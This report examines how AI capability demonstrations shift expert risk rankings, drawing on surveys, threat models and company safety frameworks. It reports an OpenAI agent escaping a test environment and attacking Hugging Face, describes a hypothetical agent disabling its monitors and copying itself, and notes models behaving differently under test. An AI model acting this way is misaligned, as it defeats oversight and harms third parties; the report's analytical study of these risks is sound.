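# How capability demonstrations change which AI risks experts rank as most urgent

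## The risks, the experts and the model releases

Researchers, companies and governments rank the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because they cannot deal with all of them at once, and their rankings change. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, expert warnings have centred at different times on false information, human extinction, biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and lost jobs. The emphasis has often shifted soon after an AI model did something for the first time. Experts may have learned something from the model about how harm would occur, or it may only have drawn their attention to one kind of harm.

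In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 categories of risk, which earlier researchers had condensed from 1,725 entries in 74 published frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, meaning the effects of very many people and firms using AI at once. Four groups are enough to follow the shifts in expert rankings since 2022: misuse, weapons, job loss and loss of control.

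### Four groups of risk

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. A criminal who clones someone's voice and phones a relative to ask for money is misusing AI, and so is a state that floods an election with invented news. False information is misuse only when somebody means to deceive. A chatbot that makes up a court case misleads its user without anyone intending to, and Saeri and colleagues categorize such accidents separately from disinformation campaigns.

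The weapons group covers AI that helps people build or use weapons, above all biological and chemical ones. For example, a model might coach a person with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus. Strictly speaking, this is a form of misuse, because the person intends harm, and Bengio and colleagues classify it that way. This report lists weapons separately because one successful attack could kill far more people than any voice scam and because companies test for weapons risks separately. Saeri and colleagues put cyberattacks in the same category as weapons, while Bengio and colleagues give them their own section, so "weapons" can rise on one list without rising on another.

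AI can cause job loss even when nobody misuses it and the software doesn't malfunction. For example, a publisher might stop hiring junior writers because a model drafts copy well enough. In evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot stop or reverse. For example, an AI agent, a system that takes actions on computers with little supervision, might switch off the software monitoring it and copy itself to machines its operators cannot reach. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and treat those cases as hypothetical.

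Human extinction is a degree of severity rather than a fifth group of risks. People who warn of it may have in mind an engineered pandemic, an AI system out of control, or both.

### Capability demonstrations

A capability demonstration is a release, test result or incident that publicly shows an AI system can do something people did not know it could do. The definition is limited to public demonstrations because a developer's own staff may have seen the ability months earlier and changed their minds then.

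Some demonstrations are product releases. ChatGPT, for example, let anyone with a browser see what a language model could write. A release reaches a huge audience, but it doesn't measure the model's capabilities, and people generalise from whatever they happened to try.

A test score is more exact, because researchers give the model a fixed set of tasks, often called a benchmark, and count the successes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, so the score is good evidence of the models' skill but weaker evidence of what would happen to a real company. A proof of an open mathematical problem is much like a test with a single question whose answer nobody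 knew. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain puzzles.

Test scores can mislead in either direction. Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release test results often overstate how useful a model is in practice. They also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

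An uplift study is a controlled experiment in which one group attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it with, for example, only the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift. This is the most direct way to learn what AI adds. Such studies are rare for weapons because they are slow and expensive, and because the law and ethics limit what researchers may ask volunteers to do.

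Real incidents can also reveal things that no test would have covered, such as how long a developer takes to notice a breach. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported that an OpenAI agent had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later. But incidents are not controlled experiments, and outsiders depend heavily on what the company discloses.

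### Threat models and urgency

A threat model is an account of how an AI capability would lead to harm, step by step. Each step is a link. Take a criminal attack on a hospital:

1. Capability: a model can find a flaw in the hospital's software and write a program that exploits it.
2. Access: criminals can get hold of that model, with its safeguards off or easy to evade.
3. Intent: some of them want to attack hospitals.
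4. Failure of defences: the hospital has not fixed the flaw, and its backups do not work.
5. Damage: the computers go down for days and patients miss treatment.

The harm happens only if every link holds. A high score on a hacking test is evidence about the capability link, but it is little evidence of whether hospitals repair their software in time. The links do affect each other, so a demonstration about one can be indirect evidence about others. For example, a cheaper tool widens access, and an easier attack may tempt people who would not have bothered before.

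The steps differ for other risks. For job loss, a model must be able to do the work, employers must adopt it and cut jobs instead of expanding output, and the displaced workers must fail to find comparable jobs. Economists mostly argue about the later steps. For loss of control, the model's propensity, or what it tends to do when free to choose, replaces criminal intent. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. They attribute much of the disagreement among experts to different expectations about these conditions.

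Two experts can give the same probability and mean different things by it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may have pictured different causal paths to the same level of catastrophe. If one expert worries about criminals with a hacking tool and another about AI agents acting on their own, the Hugging Face intrusion should probably change the second expert's estimate more than the first's, even if both gave 10% the day before.

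Risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Urgency is how soon a risk needs action, which depends on probability and severity, but also on timing and on what can be done. Suppose two dangers are equally likely and equally bad over the next five years. Governments could deal with the first within a month of the first warning signs. The second requires data centres secure enough to keep out the best-equipped thieves, and Bengio and colleagues expect some of the necessary work, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years. The second danger is more urgent today because waiting for clear evidence would use up the time needed to prepare.

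A demonstration can change how urgent a risk is without changing anyone's view of how likely the harm is in the long run. If a model reaches some ability two years earlier than experts expected, there is less time to prepare, but the eventual harm may be no more likely. Surveys seldom separate urgency from likelihood. Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each harm would be over five years, but not how easy each risk is to reduce, and they note that their list therefore ranks perceived danger. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, took seriously the possibility that AI could escape human oversight but called both the size and the urgency of that risk unclear.

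### Who the experts are, and who acts on their rankings

The experts know quite different things. Machine-learning researchers build and study the models, so they know the capability link best, but few of them know how a virus behaves in a laboratory or how firms decide whom to lay off. Subject specialists such as virologists, security engineers and labour economists know the later links but may be out of date on the models. Safety researchers study how AI systems fail and how people might control them. Many presumably chose the field because the danger already worried them, so their concern is weaker evidence than the same concern from a random sample of scientists.

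Forecasters are people with a record of predictions that others can score. They usually lack the specialists' depth, but their record gives some reason to trust their percentages. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give significantly higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who are the forecasters with the best records.

Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else and have a lot of money at stake. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI issued public warnings within days of each other, ABC News reported. It is hard to know how much weight such warnings deserve, since a warning about a product can also advertise its power.

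Survey results also depend on who takes part. Saeri and colleagues required two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. They invited 826 people through their own database and colleagues' nominations, and 163 of these completed the survey. Other participants came through a public form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than experts in general. Participants rated severity only in areas where they claimed knowledge, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

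These judgements affect both funding and testing. A joint $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI supports work such as watermarking AI-generated media, which may help against false information but does nothing against a pathogen. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when they appear. A danger outside the framework may get little testing. Even among weapons risks, evaluators have given chemical weapons less attention than biological ones.

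California shows how expert judgement can influence legislation. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024, a working group of academics wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). In the final version of June 2025, they wrote that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since their March draft, and they cited test results from the newest models. The report's scope excluded effects on work. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it in late September 2025, and Wharton's *SB 53* calls it the first US statute focused on AI safety. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk".

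### The demonstrations in order

Six demonstrations, or clusters of them, recur in the arguments over which risk should come first.

| Date | Demonstration | Kind | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 – March 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Product releases | Fluent writing on request, then high marks in professional examinations |
| September 2024 – 2025 | Reasoning models: o1 and o3 (OpenAI), R1 (DeepSeek) | Product releases and test scores | Better results in mathematics, coding and science from working through a problem in steps |
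| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Test score | First model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network |
| July 2026 | Intrusion at Hugging Face | Real incident | OpenAI's agents left a closed test and attacked another company |
| October 2026 | Mathematical proofs (OpenAI) | Closest to a test score | AI proofs of famous open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture |
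| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Product release and test score | Broke into the same institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run |

None of the six model releases is a controlled experiment. Uplift studies have mattered a good deal in the debate over biological weapons, but they come out more slowly than model releases and are less newsworthy.

### Two explanations for a change

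When a ranking changes after one of these events, the first possible explanation is that the event gave experts new evidence about the probability of a particular step in a threat model. For example, an expert who had assumed that a developer would notice within hours if its agents attacked another company had reason to reconsider in the summer of 2026.

The other explanation is salience, or how easily a risk comes to mind, whatever its probability. Psychologists call it the availability heuristic when people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Hundreds of AI agents conspiring to break into a company make a more memorable example than a slow fall in the hiring of junior writers. Sauvik Das, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets media hype out of proportion to its likelihood.

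Both explanations can apply to the same change. An expert may raise their estimate of the probability of loss of control a little because of what the Hugging Face intrusion revealed about monitoring, then raise it further because the story was in the news for weeks. A ranking shows only the combined effect, so even when real evidence explains part of a shift, the shift may still be the wrong size.

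## What expert surveys rank, and whether the answers have changed

Surveys are a good way to check whether experts have changed how they rank AI risks, because researchers fix the questions in advance and count the answers. But two surveys can produce different rankings of the same risks even when their respondents agree, because the questions differ.

### What the MIT study ranked

The most detailed ranking so far comes from Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics and risks of computing. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read everyone else's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 specialists completed all of them. The study came out in June 2026, two months after Claude Mythos Preview, but the specialists answered before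 that model's release.

For each risk, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. In the main scenario, business as usual, companies and governments add no new protections. Participants also rated a scenario with cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

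| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval) | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | below 10% |

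"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, an accident or a system acting on its own. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems.

Only 0.05 points separate the first of the five mean scores from the fifth, while precautions lowered the mean for each of the 24 risks by 0.36 to 0.53 points. A later survey could easily reverse the order of these five even if experts had learned nothing new. The confidence intervals in the table are for the chance of catastrophe, and they are wide. Even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly, though this does not rule out a real difference.

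A mean severity score can also hide how likely an expert thinks catastrophe is. Suppose one expert puts 75 points on level 3 (substantial harm) and 25 on level 5 (catastrophe), and another puts 50 points each on levels 3 and 4. Both averages are 3.5, but the first expert sees a one-in-four chance of catastrophe and the second sees none. This is how false information can score so close to dangerous capabilities on mean severity even though participants thought it much less likely to end in catastrophe.

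Sorting these five risks by the chance of catastrophe moves competitive dynamics from a tie for first place to fourth. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* website lets visitors switch between the two orders. The order changes again under the scenario with precautions, where five risks still have a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe. Two of them, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), are not in the table. A journalist who switched scenarios could therefore report that unemployment had "entered the top five" even though the experts' answers had not changed.

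Saeri and colleagues also asked every participant to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the specialists chose them. Next came power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then, at 21.6% each, dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer share a common set of facts.

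The ranking depends heavily on how the survey divides risks into categories. It lists weapons and cyberattacks as one item but splits the damage AI might do to public information across several. If disinformation and loss of consensus reality had been a single item, between 22.1% and 43.7% of participants would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both. It would have ranked first unless more than three-quarters of the people who chose one had also chosen the other.

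Overreliance and unsafe use, where people trust AI systems more than they should, ranked 8th by concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain such gaps. Participants rated severity only in areas they claimed to know, but everyone answered the question about concern, so people outside a field may have picked risks that came easily to mind. Overreliance might be one of these, since most specialists have presumably seen a colleague accept a chatbot's answer without checking it. A less worrying explanation the researchers offer is that participants cared about something the severity scale did not capture. The published results can't separate the two explanations, but the data are public and could be used to test the first. If salience outside one's own field is the cause, participants who claimed no knowledge of overreliance should have chosen it more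 often than those who claimed some.

### Open questions and lists

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much larger group and got a very different ranking. Working at University College London (UCL), they emailed researchers who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. They explain in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they did this because automated methods had worked less well.

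Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, got 3.4%.

The same people also selected harms from a list taken from a 2023 survey of the British public. Their top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open answers, the figures were only 4.0% for privacy, 1.2% for security and 0.9% for fraud. Some of the open answers classed as malicious use were probably also about cybercrime, but the gap is still large. If one team had published the open answers in 2024 and another had published the list results a year later, AI researchers would have appeared to shift their concern from malicious use in general to data use and cybercrime.

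The format changes the order because each kind of question requires a different mental task:

- With an open question, people have to produce a worry from memory. Whatever they read about last week has an advantage, and a risk they consider serious but rarely think about may get no votes.
- With a list, nobody has to remember anything, but the person who wrote the list decides what can win. A broad item collects more ticks than a narrow one.
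- With separate ratings, participants must consider every risk, including dull ones. They can also give several risks the same score, so near-ties like those in the MIT study are common.

The open question, which the survey designers influence least, is therefore the most likely to draw answers shaped by whichever risks are salient at the time. It is still worth asking. The UCL team say in the RAI UK article that they valued the answers as a picture of how researchers currently see the risks, rather than as predictions.

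O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. The figure is good evidence that few AI researchers had extinction foremost in their minds in mid-2024, but weak evidence of how likely they thought it was, because each person was asked for only one worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and expects misinformation to do damage every day could reasonably write "misinformation".

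The 3% also depends on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control", which covers keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, was a separate category and got 4.0%. Combined with existential risk, it would have reached at most 7.4%, slightly above jobs. Misuse and malicious use were also separate, though one answer filed under misuse was about a powerful tool in the wrong hands, which is hard to distinguish from malicious use. Merging those two categories would have put them clearly first, with up to 20.5%.

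The MIT study of late 2025 appears to show much more expert concern about catastrophe than the UCL survey of 2024, but we can't use the comparison to judge the effect of reasoning models. The UCL team did finish before those models appeared, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out. However, it questioned people who had written AI papers of any kind, while the MIT team questioned people who work on AI risk. The two teams also used different questions and categories.

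National security practitioners rank the risks in yet another order. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed them between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Adversarial misuse was among the top three threats to US national security for 72% of respondents, and automated disinformation came second (IST, 2026). That 72% is much higher than the 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks in the MIT study, which also used a top-three question, but "adversarial misuse" is a far broader label than any of the MIT categories, and thinking about adversaries is part of these respondents' jobs.

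Some surveys are useful even though they don't rank risks. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another US think tank, asked experts who would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. About 46% expected only a few actors, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups, with few people in between. CFR attributes the split to incompatible views on whether progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power or new methods will make advanced models small and cheap. These views affect who a threat model assumes will have access to advanced AI. An expert who expects only a few actors has reason to worry about concentrated power, while one who expects dozens has reason to worry about terrorists and criminals, even if they agree completely on what today's models can do.

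### The same questions before and after ChatGPT

Measuring whether opinion has changed requires asking the same question at two dates. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at major machine-learning conferences since 2016. By luck, one survey ran in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and another in the autumn of 2023, after GPT-4. The first drew responses from 738 researchers and the second from 2,778.

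Experts' forecasts of progress changed a lot. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. In 2023, little more than a year later, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous forecast.

The probability researchers gave to the worst outcome hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. Both surveys asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports a median of 5% for the worst category in the 2022 survey, and the median was again 5% in the 2023 survey.

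The researchers seem to have concluded from ChatGPT and its successors that AI is advancing faster than they expected, without becoming more pessimistic about the eventual outcome. These views are consistent because the question about outcomes had no deadline, and a risk can become more urgent without becoming more likely. One could object that having less time to prepare makes a bad outcome more likely, and that a researcher who believes this should also have raised their estimate of that probability.

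The median can also stay the same while many people change their answers. People tend to answer questions like this in round numbers, and if many choose exactly 5%, a good number can raise or lower their answers before the median changes. The median also stays the same when equal numbers of people cross it in opposite directions.

The sample also changed between the two rounds, with invitations going to authors at two conferences in 2022 and at six publication venues in 2023. This probably doesn't explain much of the 13-year shift, because in 2023 the authors from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. However, mostly different individuals answered in each round, and nobody can trace how any one of them reacted to ChatGPT.

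Even the size of the shift depends on wording. Grace's team asked a separate random group when machines will be able to do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the date for jobs was 48 years closer than in the 2022 survey, while the date for tasks was 13 years closer.

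Unlike the results above, one question in the 2023 round compares risks. It asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. About 86% of respondents thought AI-generated false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. ChatGPT and the image generators of the time may have prompted this concern, but the question was new in 2023, so the surveys can't show whether researchers would have put false information first in 2022 as well.

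In AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a forum user asked for newer surveys, and Grace replied on July 30, 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. At the start of 2026, the AI Impacts blog still listed no such results. The 2024 results would be the first chance to see whether the concern question gives a different order a year later.

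### The dispute over extinction questions

Critics think AI Impacts should not have asked for a probability of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that half of the respondents in 2023 had put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, and argued that such a question promotes the idea it is supposed to measure. One critic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions, because he felt that many of them started from the assumptions of people who already feared an AI catastrophe.

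O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, when nobody may know. They argue that a single number hides both the uncertainty and the variety of opinion. They add that the organisation behind the survey has a particular interest in existential risk.

Grace replied to criticisms of the method in an FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025. Her team had written to every author they could reach at the chosen venues, kept the subject vague in the invitation, and paid people to take part, so that people worried about AI would not be the only ones to respond. About 15% responded. Nearly all of them answered some version of the extinction questions, contrary to a rumour that only a handful had. The team also gave different wordings to random groups so that readers could see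 how much the phrasing mattered.

Question wording also mattered for extinction risk. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10% for humans' inability to control AI causing the same thing. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that a vivid cause can raise an estimate.

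Numerical format can matter even more. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among respondents who answered in percentages. Among those who answered in the form "1 in X", it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Percentages make it awkward to express anything much below 1%, and "1 in X" may push people towards large values of X. A gap this wide makes the level of any single estimate hard to trust.

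The change between two survey rounds is more reliable than the level in either one. If a question biases answers upward, it should do so in both years, so the difference is still informative. Grace's team kept the questions almost identical for this reason. But the comparison can still mislead if the mix of respondents changes. Dietterich dropped out after reading the questions, so a vague invitation did not keep him in the sample. If more sceptics do the same each year because the survey has become famous, the remaining sample will look more worried over time.

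Grace's measures substantially weaken the criticism that the respondents were a self-selected group of pessimists. They do less to address the UCL team's objection, because machine-learning researchers lack knowledge of the long-run future and careful sampling can't supply it.

### Asking the same people twice

The best way to avoid the sampling problem is to survey the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes one such comparison. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer questions every month. It asked them one question in the summer of 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

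Panelists forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. For the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the institute compared each person's two forecasts:

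| Group | Mean in summer 2025 | Mean in April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

About 74% of respondents stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The average moved rather little, considering that AI improved quickly in the nine months between the surveys and that Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview by the time the second one opened.

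But one point on this scale is the whole distance from credit cards to electricity, so it would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the panel did not change their minds. The level that each person thought most likely shows the change more clearly. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and among superforecasters that level overtook "technology of the decade" as the most common choice.

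It would be odd if the 11% who moved down by more than a point had all looked at the AI progress of those nine months and concluded that the technology would matter much less. Some may have had good reasons, but others probably forgot their earlier answer and gave a different number. If so, some of the upward moves among the other 15% are noise too, and only the difference between the two groups is evidence of a shared shift.

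The panel estimated the size of AI's effects, counting good and bad together. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A forecaster who moved from level 7 to level 8 may have been thinking of medical advances, so these figures don't show whether anyone now ranks cyberattacks above job loss. The panel's separate forecasts of catastrophe are more relevant, but they give probabilities and don't rank risks by priority.

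A summary can misstate the results of even a careful panel. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would do things like compress years of research into days. But the panelists had estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A panelist who was certain that the outcome would be ambiguous and that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 25%, even while giving the scenario itself almost no chance. The institute corrected its report after critics noticed the error.

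### Support for slowing down

In early November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The survey came after the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's mathematical proofs, so those events may have changed researchers' minds.

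Two earlier results are only loosely comparable with it. In 2023 Grace's team asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed, and 38% faster. In 2024 the UCL team asked whether people agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew reported that 29% agreed and about four in ten disagreed.

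The figures for caution, 35% in 2023, about 40% in 2024 and more than half in 2026, may reflect a real rise, but they are not directly comparable. A researcher who was happy with the speed of AI in 2024 would have disagreed with "as quickly as possible" without wanting anyone to slow down. The speed of AI also changed, so someone who wanted progress at the 2023 rate all along could have chosen "current speed" in 2023 and "slower" in 2026. The 2023 choices also did not include stopping.

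Wanting to slow AI development is a view about policy, and researchers can hold it for different reasons. One may fear systems that improve themselves, another may fear mass unemployment, and a third may think companies need more time for testing. A majority in favor of slowing down would suggest that overall concern has risen, but it would not show which risk researchers now rank as most urgent.

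### When different people answer

Most of these comparisons can mislead because the set of people answering may have changed, which is easy to miss when response rates are low. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them consider loss of control the most urgent risk. In the first survey, a tenth of each group responds, so 20 of the 100 respondents, or 20%, rank loss of control first. Then an AI agent breaks into a company and makes the news. Nobody changes their mind, but the worried researchers are now twice as likely to respond. The second survey has 40 of them and the same 80 others, so the share rises to 33%.

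Response rates in real surveys are low enough for this to happen. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, out of 99,516 invited. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to be typical. The MIT team received responses from 20% of the specialists it invited directly.

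A low response rate biases a survey when people's reasons for responding are connected to their answers. It creates a false change between rounds only if that connection grows stronger or weaker, and a dramatic demonstration is the kind of event that would strengthen it. Researchers can check for this by going back to earlier respondents, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, or by comparing respondents with people who didn't respond. The second check is limited because researchers can easily look up people's age, country and employer, but not their opinions.

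Readers sometimes fail to notice that two surveys polled different populations. In 2026, organisers polled people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, and 59 responded. Comparing their forecasts with those of the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 mostly means comparing safety leaders with ordinary AI researchers, and the two years or so between the surveys may explain very little of the gap.

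The same thing can happen in public debate. If ten well-known scientists start warning about loss of control in the same month, they may have changed their minds, or they may have held that view for years and spoken up because journalists had started asking. The only way to tell is to look up what each of them said before.

In none of the surveys above did the same specialists rank the same list of risks shortly before and shortly after a demonstration, which would settle whether demonstrations change the rankings. Saeri and colleagues recommend tracking expert judgement as AI improves, and their study would make a good starting point because it has 24 fixed definitions and answers from just before the events of 2026. A follow-up would ideally survey the 214 people who completed all three rounds. It would also compare the chance of catastrophe as well as the rank, because the means are so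 close that a trivial change in score could move a risk up several places.

The national security survey would be another good one to repeat. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the recent incidents involving loss of control had all happened after the survey closed, and added, "I'm sure they would have influenced the results." Many respondents had already told the team that they had revised their predictions in the preceding months. Tkeshelashvili is probably right, but this is a guess about how officials would answer, and the institute could test it by sending them the same questionnaire again.

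## Comparing successive risk lists from AI companies and governments

Companies and public bodies often revise their lists of AI risks and usually explain the changes, while survey teams seldom ask the same people the same questions twice. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

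A new edition of a risk list can add or drop a risk, or change how strictly it is treated. These lists rarely rank their risks, so a change doesn't necessarily show which risks are most urgent. But each change has a date and often a stated reason, which readers can compare with what AI models had recently been shown to do.

### What a change to a list can mean

A risk can leave a list because the organisation thinks it has shrunk, or because the organisation has changed its rule for what belongs there. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote its rule down. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

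- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could repair it.

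OpenAI puts some risks that fail these criteria into "research categories", which it studies without the full set of tests and safeguards. None of the criteria covers how likely the harm is, beyond requiring that it be plausible. OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category in April 2025, explaining that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The difficulty of getting material is a reason to think an attack less likely, but the obstacles to studying the problem suggest only that OpenAI can't measure the risk.

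Headings can also mislead readers who compare editions. OpenAI's 2023 edition had a single category called "model autonomy", which the 2025 edition split up. AI self-improvement stayed on the main list, while a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help became a research category because OpenAI considered the threat model too immature. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised the new edition for its stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication. Although that risk had formally moved down, having its own category made it easier to notice.

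The 2025 edition had no category called "loss of control" either. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI had put the risk of a model escaping its test environment or evading its monitors under cybersecurity, where someone skimming the headings would have missed it.

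### Three companies' lists, 2023 to 2026

The table compares the main editions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. It leaves out some smaller revisions by Anthropic. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Date | Edition | Risks tracked, or what changed | Reason the company gave |
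|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Catastrophic misuse; models that can act autonomously | First edition |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | First edition |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI that speeds up AI research | First edition |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | CBRN; AI that does AI research; cyber operations under investigation | Lessons from a year of using the policy |
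| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Added deceptive alignment; dropped autonomy as a separate domain | To detect when a model could start to undermine human control |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added thresholds for CBRN and for AI research | To clarify which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement; dropped persuasion; demoted nuclear weapons and most of autonomy | The five criteria for tracking |
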